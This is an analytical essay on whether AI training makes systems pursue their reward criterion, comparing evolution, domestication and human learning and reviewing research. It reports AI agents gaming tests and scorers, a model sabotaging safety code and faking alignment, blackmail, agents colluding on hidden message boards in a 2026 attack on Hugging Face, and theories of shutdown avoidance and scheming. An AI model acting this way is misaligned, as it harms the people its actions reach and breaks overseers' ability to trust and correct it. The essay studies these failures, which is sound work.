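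Critics reply that a network with room for complicated rules does not necessarily learn them. Many settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviours tend to correspond to more settings, so gradient descent is more likely to find them. Experiments also suggest that training is more regular than one might expect from the size of the networks. Separately trained networks can often be joined by a path of intermediate networks that all perform well, and models trained on different data can represent things so similarly that one model can use another's representations without further training.

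Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has some bias towards simple solutions but think it is much weaker than in natural selection. Even a strong bias would not guarantee that an AI learns the intended goal. "Tell the truth" is simpler than "tell the truth unless nobody can check", but "say what the listener will approve of" is also simple. If human graders sometimes approve of pleasant falsehoods, seeking approval may fit the training data better than honesty does.

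The wide channel can also carry corrections. Developers can show a network billions of examples of the response they want, whereas no breeder could produce a dog that speaks English. A wide channel therefore makes an AI more likely to do what the examples show and the scores reward. Whether this is good for the developers depends on how well the examples and scores reflect what they want.

### Concepts that arrive before the goals

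In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith says that making early humans want fitness directly "wasn't even an option for natural selection", because they had no concept of it. In AI training, the concepts usually come first. A language model is pretrained on a great deal of human writing about helpfulness, honesty and harm, and developers then reward it for being helpful and honest. Carlsmith thinks that having the concepts so early makes them more likely to become part of the model's motives.

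The reason is similar to why a taste for sugar was easier to evolve than a desire for health. If a pretrained model already represents whether an answer would help the person asking, training can strengthen the effect of that representation on what the model writes without having to build the concept first.

A system can still have a concept without being motivated by it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a system can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. They compare a language model to a person shut in a box with trillions of examples of conversation between two alien creatures. That person might learn to predict every expression of horror at the betrayal of a friend without ever caring about either creature. Similarly, a biologist can still want ice cream and not adopt inclusive fitness as a goal, despite understanding it perfectly.

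The biologist's desires were in place before she studied biology, whereas a pretrained model already has the relevant concepts when training starts to reward it, so she is not a fair comparison. The prisoner is a better comparison up to the end of pretraining, but his case shows only that prediction alone doesn't necessarily make anyone care about what they predict. Later training changes what the model tends to do, and it could connect those concepts to the model's motives.

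Training could instead connect a model's goals to a concept the developers did not intend. The human writing from which a model learns about honesty also covers exams, flattery and what graders look for. If graders reward honest answers, a model whose goal is honesty and a model whose goal is approval will give the same answers until a dishonest answer would earn more approval. Having these concepts early therefore makes it easier for a model to acquire either the goal its developers intended or the goal of meeting the selection criterion.

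One writer who is hopeful about AI training describes how a model can use the same concept in two ways. Models can often recognise that a distressed user's belief is irrational, and developers have trained some of them to question such beliefs gently. But models sometimes endorse the delusion, which the writer blames on training that also rewards them for being pleasant company. A model may recognise the delusion equally well whether it questions or endorses it, so better understanding would not correct the mistake.

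Carlsmith thinks AI motives will quite likely still be partly strange, but he is less worried about this than Yudkowsky and Soares are. A program that sorts pictures of cats can be useful without agreeing with people about every picture. Similarly, he thinks an AI that reliably refuses to seize power could be safe even if its reasons for refusing seem odd to us. A close match between an AI's motives and ours matters much more if the AI will pursue its own long-term aims with great power and no one able to correct it.

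### A selector with foresight

Natural selection cannot look ahead, but AI developers can. For this reason, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy for AI training and prefers animal breeding. He thinks people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the range of present human behaviour. If the friendliest and cleverest people ran the breeding programme carefully in each generation, he finds it plausible that it would fail only once people's abilities were far beyond those of current humans.

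A later version of the argument adds evidence from dogs. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol. They also respond to human faces with a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonds. Many breeds hardly ever attack people without provocation, and most exceptions come from breeds that people selected for aggression. Training may be an even better tool than breeding, because a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, whereas gradient descent computes an improvement to every parameter.

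Foxes provide a more controlled test. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, selecting the animals that showed the least fear and aggression toward people. Within ten generations, some of the young wagged their tails and whined for human attention. His colleagues later bred a separate line for aggression, and those foxes attacked people who came near. The experiment shows that one species can acquire opposite attitudes to people depending on what breeders select for. It does not show how quickly wild animals would change, because the foxes came from fur farms, where people had already bred them for decades.

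In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would make AI systems selfish and hungry for power. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's definition, under which selection occurs whenever individuals vary, the variations affect how many successors they have, and successors inherit the variations. AI systems on a competitive market meet all three conditions. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use domestication to answer Hendrycks.

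Boudry and Friederich point out that Lewontin's definition of natural selection, which Hendrycks uses, does not specify who or what does the selecting. It therefore also covers the breeding of dogs such as cocker spaniels. Wild animals are mostly selfish because unguided selection rewards looking after oneself, but a dog that bites its owner may be killed before it can breed. As Darwin wrote, people select for their own good, while nature selects for the good of the animal. Hendrycks's conclusion that AI systems will tend to be selfish requires unguided selection, so meeting Lewontin's definition is not enough to support it.

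Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are barely domesticated by this test, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated as long as people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People breed fighting dogs, and an army that built AI weapons would select for lethality. AI systems also might not stay domesticated. If they began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power, unguided selection could replace human selection. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous.

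A clever AI might also work out which traits its developers are selecting for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would pretend only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to prove. But an AI could have a reason to pretend without being selfish. Bostrom's pi machine would have a reason to pass the tests if failing them meant its developers would change its goal. Boudry and Friederich limit their argument to selfishness that natural selection builds up over many generations, and accept that their argument does not rule out other kinds of deception.

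Dog breeding cannot show how likely such pretence is, because dogs do not understand that they are being selected and so cannot behave well in order to be chosen as parents. The fox experiment has the same limit. Domestication is good evidence that selectors can instil a liking for people in animals that do not understand the selection, but it is much weaker evidence about agents that understand it.

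Another reply to the breeding analogy is that selection may not control traits that nobody checks. Tigers are bright orange because the animals they hunt have trouble telling orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see, but it didn't keep them from being conspicuous to anyone with better colour vision. Developers may also be unable to see some aspects of their systems. Dog breeders start from a familiar animal and change it a little at a time, and they still produced pugs that struggle to breathe. AI developers begin with less knowledge than dog breeders do.

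Tests can reduce this problem in situations like those tested. If a system behaves well in 1,000 situations drawn independently and at random from all those it will face, developers can be 95 per cent confident that it will misbehave in fewer than 0.3 per cent of the full set. This calculation does not cover kinds of situations that the developers left out. Unlike natural selection, developers can also search for difficult cases and partly examine a network's internal workings, but they can test for a danger only after they suspect it or come across it by chance.

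Developers cannot easily test what an AI would do with enough power to ignore them. Gaining that power would be the kind of change that modern technology brought to humans by giving them many new ways to get what they wanted. A king who doubts a general's loyalty has a similar problem. He can give the general one battalion and see what he does, but a disloyal general may wait until he has the whole army. The king could also pretend to hand over the throne, but the general would probably see through it.

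Christiano's proposal partly answers this by making the steps small. In each generation, careful breeders would deal with creatures only slightly more capable than the last and could correct what went wrong. This works less well if abilities grow quickly, companies race one another, or a flaw stays hidden through many steps. Loyalty also might not be enough. The writer who used dogs as evidence imagines superintelligent dogs that love their owners but replace them with artificial owners who play more.

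Developers' foresight makes a match more likely than it was in natural selection, because they can choose the criterion, watch the results and try again. Their advantage is greatest where they can recognise bad behaviour.

### Learning within a lifetime

Some researchers think that the best comparison for AI training is a person's own upbringing. The neuroscience and AI researcher Steven Byrnes sets out this analogy in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly what people can):

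| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| The genome | The program code for training and running an agent |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained agent |

The table has no row for evolution because engineers fill that role in AI training. They write the code, including the reward, as evolution produced the genome.

Byrnes argues that the usual comparison with evolution depends on three conditions. An automatic search must produce the intelligent system, the search must do most of the design, and the system must then be able to think without the search still running. Humans meet the last condition because they can solve hard problems within their own lifetimes, without further evolution. Byrnes doubted that advanced AI would meet all three. Automatic search suits things that are very complicated but need little computation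 to run, such as a program that recognises trucks in pictures. A learning method needs a lot of computation to run and rests on fairly simple principles, so he expected people to design it themselves, much as the Wright brothers designed their aircraft using what they had learned from birds.

People designed the learning methods behind today's language models, but the models' ability to reason came mostly from gradient descent. Their designers understand the trained networks poorly, and the models can answer questions without further training. Language models thus come close to meeting all three conditions, although Byrnes, who wrote when GPT-3 was new, did not think such models would be enough for AGI by themselves. The evolution analogy fits them better than his argument suggests, at least in this respect.

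In the lifetime analogy, by contrast, the brain's innate reward system responds to things like sweetness, warmth and approval, and a child's goals develop partly through what it rewards, but most adults do not end up wanting reward itself. Suppose a doctor offered to stimulate the pleasure centres of a woman's brain for the rest of her life, but she could never see her children again. She would probably refuse. Her reward system helped her come to love her children, and she now wants them to be happy, whatever happens in her brain.

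So the selection inference fails here too, if it means that the learner will want its own reward. But it fails much less badly than the prediction that people will want fitness. People usually come to care about things that were present when they were rewarded, such as particular friends, foods and places. An observer who knew a child's rewards and experiences could predict a good deal about the adult. Pope develops this idea in what he calls shard theory, which he explains in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023). He starts from what AI training and human learning have in common, and suggests that both may produce many desires that different situations activate, rather than one goal that the agent pursues everywhere.

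Developers also have more control than the genome does. Innate rewards are largely fixed, and they sometimes make humiliating or hitting someone pleasant. Parents have to work against such rewards, whereas developers who notice that they are rewarding cruelty can change the reward. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* claims only that human learning is more informative about AI than evolution is, which it considers a very low bar.

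Replying to CuriousApe11, Byrnes agreed that evolution mostly designed a learning method, but noted that another school gives much more weight to what is innate. He counts Cosmides, Tooby and the psychologist Steven Pinker in that school and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to it than he is. If the genome specifies many adult desires in some detail, then evolution did more to shape them, and its failure to make us want fitness is stronger evidence about selection processes in general. Byrnes added that people who distrust the evolution analogy can drop it and still show that training with a reward need not produce an agent that wants to maximize the reward, or even knows what the reward is.

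One proposal uses both analogies at once. Evolution corresponds to the whole field of AI research, which keeps the designs that work, and a person's lifetime corresponds to one training run. Human goals differ both from what would maximize people's innate rewards and from what would maximize their fitness. An AI's goals could likewise differ from what would maximize its reward and from what its developers intended. A critic of this proposal expects the gap between an AI's goals and its developers' intentions to be much smaller than the gap between human goals and fitness, because developers can directly reward what they want, while evolution could only reward things that had helped people reproduce.

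The table shows how each difference affects the chance that an AI will adopt its selection criterion as a goal, compared with the chance that humans would adopt fitness as theirs.

| Difference | Effect on a match in AI | Who argues so | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training adjusts the parameters that do the thinking | More likely | Pope | Critics who say that fine control does not determine behaviour in new conditions |
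| Much more information gets through | More likely, but possibly at the cost of honesty | Yudkowsky and Soares, on honesty | Critics who expect training to find simple solutions |
| Concepts of human wishes come before the reward | More likely, for both the criterion and the developers' intended goal | Carlsmith, on the intended goal | Yudkowsky and Soares, who stress that understanding is not caring |
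| Developers have foresight | More likely where they can recognise bad behaviour | Christiano; Boudry and Friederich, on selfishness | Critics who point to unchecked traits and untestable situations |
| A lifetime of learning, not evolution, corresponds to training | Wanting the reward itself is still not assured, but goals stay closer to what it rewarded | Byrnes; Pope | Researchers who think that most human desires are innate |

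## What trained AI systems show about capability and goals

Trained AI systems provide a second set of cases for the selection inference. Their developers know the selection criterion exactly, because they wrote it, and can test a trained system in many different situations, neither of which is possible with a species. The cases are not independent, though, because developers train many systems using much the same text and methods.

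### Three outcomes of training

Natural selection has a criterion but no intentions, whereas AI developers have both. A developer may want programs that work, for example, but score a system by whether its programs pass automatic tests. Training can then turn out in three ways. The system may come to pursue the training criterion itself, the aim its developers intended, or a proxy. (Strictly, the intended aim is also a proxy if it only went along with the score, but it is the one the developers hoped for.)

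Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes the tests. The agent might develop the goal of writing working programs, getting a high score, or just making the tests pass.

| Situation | Wants a working program | Wants a high score | Wants to see tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task with sound tests | Writes a good program | Writes a good program | Writes a good program |
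| Hard task, and the agent can edit the tests | Leaves the tests alone | Edits the tests | Edits the tests |
| The same, but the agent knows that a person will score the program by using it | Leaves the tests alone | Leaves the tests alone | Edits the tests |

On ordinary tasks, an agent is equally likely to write good programs whichever of these wishes it has, so the developer can't infer its wish from those programs, however many she sees. She learns something by making cheating possible, and more by changing how the agent believes it will be scored. Even then, an agent that suspects it is being tested may behave as if it wanted a working program, and a real system could have several of these wishes at once.

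### Goals that come apart in new conditions

Hubinger and colleagues' agent, which might pursue either doors or red things, was hypothetical. Langosco, Koch and colleagues soon produced real agents of this kind, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained one to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding obstacles as competently as before. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

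Greater ability does not correct this fault. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with separate models of how the world works and what earns reward. If its model of reward is wrong, improving its model of the world can make matters worse, because the agent will pursue the wrong goal more competently. A more capable player of the coin game might simply reach the end of the level sooner.

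*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers every goal that is consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, which it calls the training-compatible goal set. It assumes that the agent has learned one of these goals and then faces a new choice between shutting down and avoiding shutdown. The paper proves that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in this setting. This is close to Bostrom's point about survival, but it starts from the goals that fit a particular training history rather than from all possible goals. The result is less informative about a training method that strongly favours a few goals in the set.

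*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimize their largest regret in any level, instead of the usual method of maximizing their average score across levels. Regret is how far an agent's score in a level falls short of the best possible score. Suppose the coin is worth 1 point and lies away from the end in one level in a thousand. An agent that always runs to the end, and never reaches the coin by luck when it is elsewhere, averages 0.999, so training that stops once the average is nearly perfect may accept it. The proposed method would reject this agent because its largest regret is 1.

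The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than the standard method, though they did not always find the policy that minimizes the largest regret. These methods still need some training levels in which the intended goal and the unintended one lead to different behavior. Our ancestors' environment had no sperm banks, so selection could not have used them to distinguish a desire for fitness from a desire for sex.

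### When cheating scores better

In the coin game, the unintended goal scored as well in training as the intended one. Sometimes an unintended goal scores better, and a system may then learn reward hacking, earning reward in ways its developers did not intend. Suppose 2 per cent of coding tasks are impossible but have tests that an agent can fool, and two agents each solve 90 per cent of the other tasks. An agent that cheats on the impossible tasks passes 90.2 per cent of all tasks, while an honest one passes 88.2 per cent. Gradient descent would favour the agent that cheats, although both are equally good programmers.

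Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied what happens when a model learns to cheat in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, then rewarded it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to those tasks. When they asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning showed it pretending to share its developers' aims.

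Wanting a high score does not explain all of this behavior. The sabotage might have helped a system that wanted to keep cheating, because it would have weakened a tool for detecting cheating. But the model also cooperated with malicious users, which had not been rewarded in training.

The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Their explanation is that the model had already learned to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission to cheat broke the association. Similarly, a child who lies in a card game that allows lying does not come to think of himself as a liar.

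Two models can earn their reward through the same behaviour and still behave differently in other situations. This is hard to explain if training simply gives a model the goal of meeting the criterion it is trained on. The experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers taught the model about cheating and chose tasks that allowed it. It does suggest that what a model learns from human writing before reward training affects which motives the reward produces.

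### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks. The agents were meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three people from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked.

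An AI model labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 as interested in shared infrastructure or credentials. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30, though these motives were often hard to tell apart.

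The agents' mistakes are more revealing than the labels. Each task required the agent to obtain a hidden string through a specified weakness in a program. By the benchmark authors' estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to do this way. Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the string for any task. An agent that wanted only to hand in the right string could have done so then and received full marks. But these agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a string obtained without using the specified weakness, so they spent days looking for ways to satisfy it.

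This resembles the bottom row of the table, where the agent's behavior depends on how it believes the score is worked out. It is good evidence that the agents wanted to pass, and not just to produce the string. It is also evidence that they did not have the intended aim, since the instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness and they often acknowledged that their actions were outside the task. A reader of one investigator's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete the task. That may be right, but only if completing the task means getting the scorer to mark it as complete.

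A wish for a high score does not explain all of the agents' behavior either. Agents freely shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to others. One agent with a very large budget left was reluctant to end its run early for an experiment, but agreed after others urged it to. It reasoned that its prospects might already be close to nothing, so by its own estimate it may have had little to lose. Other agents described their help as altruistic.

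An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had received some training in collaboration. If helping teammates had usually earned reward, a wish to help them would be a proxy for reward, and it would have persisted here even when helping one another meant cheating. The investigators did not examine this because their remit did not cover how training caused the behaviour.

Ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did, though one refused to join the attack and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it thought this would be improper. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none tried to. They also found many plans to deceive automatic checks but very little reasoning about how to hide from people. This is some evidence against the idea that the agents were secretly working towards a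 distant goal, though the investigators say their search could have missed clearer cases.

About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and hundreds of copies provide little more evidence than one case. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of the causes of its behaviour.

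### Predicting motives from what training rewards

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, sets out a way to predict an AI system's motives. It considers cognitive patterns, the parts of a system's thinking that influence what it does, such as a wish or a habit. Training strengthens or weakens each pattern according to the behaviour it produces. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore predict which patterns will drive the system once people are using it by asking which ones would produce behaviour during training that causes them to be kept.

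A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that do well on this test. Each has at least a rough human counterpart.

| Pattern | What it pursues | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Influence after training, or something close to it such as reward, for its own sake | A man who donates sperm only to spread his genes |
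| Schemer | Some long-term goal, with success in training as a means | A king who wants grandsons so that he can keep the throne |
| Kludge | A collection of things that tended to earn reward | Most people, who want food, sex, respect and living children |

"Fitness" here means success in training. AIs with the best versions of the three patterns behave identically during training, and all of them would cheat whenever cheating raised their scores. An AI that wants to do what its developers intended can compete with them only if the scoring seldom rewards anything else.

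The differences appear later, when a fitness-seeker that wants reward will look for new ways to get it as opportunities arise, and a schemer may try to take power once it can. A kludge is less likely to carry out an unprecedented plan competently, because its wants suit the situations it met in training. But people have a kludge of wants and are still very good at unprecedented plans, so a capable kludge might be less predictable than the post suggests.

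Human evolution could hardly have produced anything but a kludge at first, because our distant ancestors had no concept of fitness. A pretrained language model already has concepts of training and reward, so the other two patterns are possible from the start.

A single goal of getting reward also looks simpler than a long list of goals, so it might be easier to learn in training. But wanting reward does not tell an agent how to write programs, just as the rule "win" in Symons's example does not tell a player how to play chess. Once the agent has learned to write programs, wanting reward may add little to its performance. It would help most where tasks vary too much for any set of habits to cover, and where an agent does better by working out what each scorer rewards.

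Researchers have since tried to work out which pattern is most likely. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports early signs of motivations that resemble reward-seeking, and argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take several related motives seriously. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misaligned behaviour of current systems as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. It argues that fitness-seekers are safer than schemers in many ways but still a serious concern.

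In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, Anders and Alex distinguish systems that want reward only for the current task from systems that also care about later reward. They expect reinforcement learning to favour the first kind, and think this is the most likely result. The second kind could survive training if the pressure against it is weak, or if it performs well in order to protect its goals from change. They think this last possibility is moderately likely, and conclude that it is not obvious which kind of system will appear in the near future.

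By these standards, the agents in the July incident look like a mixture of fitness-seeker and kludge. Their interest in the scorer suggests fitness-seeking, but their help for one another and their occasional scruples look more like parts of a kludge. If they were pure fitness-seekers that cared only about their own current tasks, we would expect more of them to use the others' discoveries without offering anything in return, but the investigators saw little of this.

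An AI system's unintended wants are not necessarily dangerous. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares some of them to hunger. Natural selection made people care strongly about food, but food is now cheap enough in many places that people seldom take desperate measures to get it. If an AI system wants something equally cheap, developers could provide it so the system has no reason to evade their control.

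The follow-up post warns that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of AI motives. The model also leaves out culture. Much of what people want comes from cultural evolution, and AI systems with better memories that talk to one another might develop something similar. In only a few days, the July agents adopted rules for vetoing one another's plans, and one reasoned that it should obey the collective.

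### Training the bad behaviour away

Developers can also try to change what they dislike in a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to correct in small language models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single processor, and compared the results on three to five tests. Chen and colleagues then checked the results with another test that the agents had never seen.

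For all ten faults, the leading method improved on the untreated model in the unseen test. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. However, the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of many attempts.

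When the agents improved a model on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to new situations, but it did when they had to improve the model on several different tests together. The coin game showed the same effect on a smaller scale. Varied training made it harder for a model to score well while learning something other than what its trainers wanted.

In a further experiment, agents using Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its usual training in good behaviour. After about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, they had raised its score in simulated conversations to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. So a fairly small amount of training can change a capable model's behaviour a great deal, whereas nobody could have changed a human ancestor's wants that much in so little time.

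Chen and colleagues identified cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score. A higher score gained by luck would have been worthless to anyone who wanted better models, so these agents were pursuing the score, at least in those attempts. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from a cheating attempt.

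The motives of the corrected models are harder to determine. A model that stops deceiving people in tests may have come to value honesty, or may have learned what such tests reward. The unseen test and the simulated conversations make such narrow learning less likely, but the models could still have acquired a broad wish for approval. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would persist after extensive training on other tasks, and they limit their conclusion to faults that researchers can measure.

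*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research will be less reliable where people cannot easily judge the results. If training rewards agents for research that reviewers accept, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. The selection inference fails again here because training selects for reviewers' approval, while the intended aim is sound research.

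### Two readings of the evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI systems already show a mismatch like the one between human drives and fitness. Their online supplement lists six cases, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users excessively, and chatbots that encouraged delusions. They say the list looks just like what one would expect if AI systems had alien drives that only mostly coincide with helpfulness.

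Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that every item on the list is recognisably human. People blackmail, flatter and cheat, and the hatred that one chatbot expressed had a human precedent in Hitler. They add that such behaviour is rare, since millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that training never covered and hardly ever catch one plotting against them. They think this direct evidence should count for more than a comparison with evolution, and like Pope they stress that gradient descent adjusts the network itself. All three founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have an interest in the answer.

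They are right that Yudkowsky and Soares's list of failures is weak evidence for alien drives. But a drive can be human, like the drive to flatter, and still not be what the developers intended. The list also doesn't show that proxies are common, because Yudkowsky and Soares collected failures, and in some of them the system may have pursued its training criterion itself rather than a proxy. If users gave higher ratings to flattery, a model that flattered them was doing what its training rewarded.

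The two sides also disagree about what good behaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendly manner is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it until it was friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of a colleague who brings biscuits to the office, since he might be planning to poison everyone. The comparison is a little unfair, because we know a great deal about why colleagues bring biscuits, and this one has not been trained to seem generous. Still, if AI systems had murderous plans and were bad at hiding them, somebody would probably have noticed. Their good behaviour is therefore some evidence against badly hidden plans, but it doesn't rule out a system that behaves well because it wants approval.

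Bad behaviour can be rare overall but common in particular situations. Suppose an agent cheats on 90 per cent of impossible tasks and no others, and one task in 10,000 is impossible. It will cheat on 0.009 per cent of its tasks, and most of its users will think it completely honest. In the July incident, which happened after Barnett and colleagues wrote, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. But these agents were mostly trying to pass a test, and Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking as one of the most plausible risks from future AI. The incident fits their expectations about motives better than their confidence that bad behaviour is rare.

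They also offer a human example of training that works. A person who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very likely come to condemn it too. Most people in such places did believe it was wrong, but medieval merchants raised on this teaching often lent at interest and hid it in the exchange rates on foreign bills. Some of them presumably thought that this made the lending acceptable, and others had learned only not to do it openly.

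Barnett and colleagues complain that no observation seems able to count against the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares, who have said that each new generation of friendly models was compatible with it. The complaint is fair, and the situations in the table suggest what such an observation could be. If capable systems kept refusing to cheat when they could do so safely and gain from it, in many situations unlike their training, that would be evidence that they had acquired the intended aim. *From personas to intentions* discusses another way to gather evidence, which is to use a model's behaviour, its explanations and traces of its internal workings to reconstruct the principles it follows.

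Yudkowsky and Soares would still object that developers can run such tests only on systems too weak to escape correction, and that a gap separates these from systems strong enough to escape it. Barnett and colleagues expect no sharp gap. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but could not conquer the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, in which developers can observe problems and correct them. The work on the ten faults supports their view where developers know what to measure. But correction also depends on noticing a problem in time, and OpenAI has said that its agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, two months before the attack.
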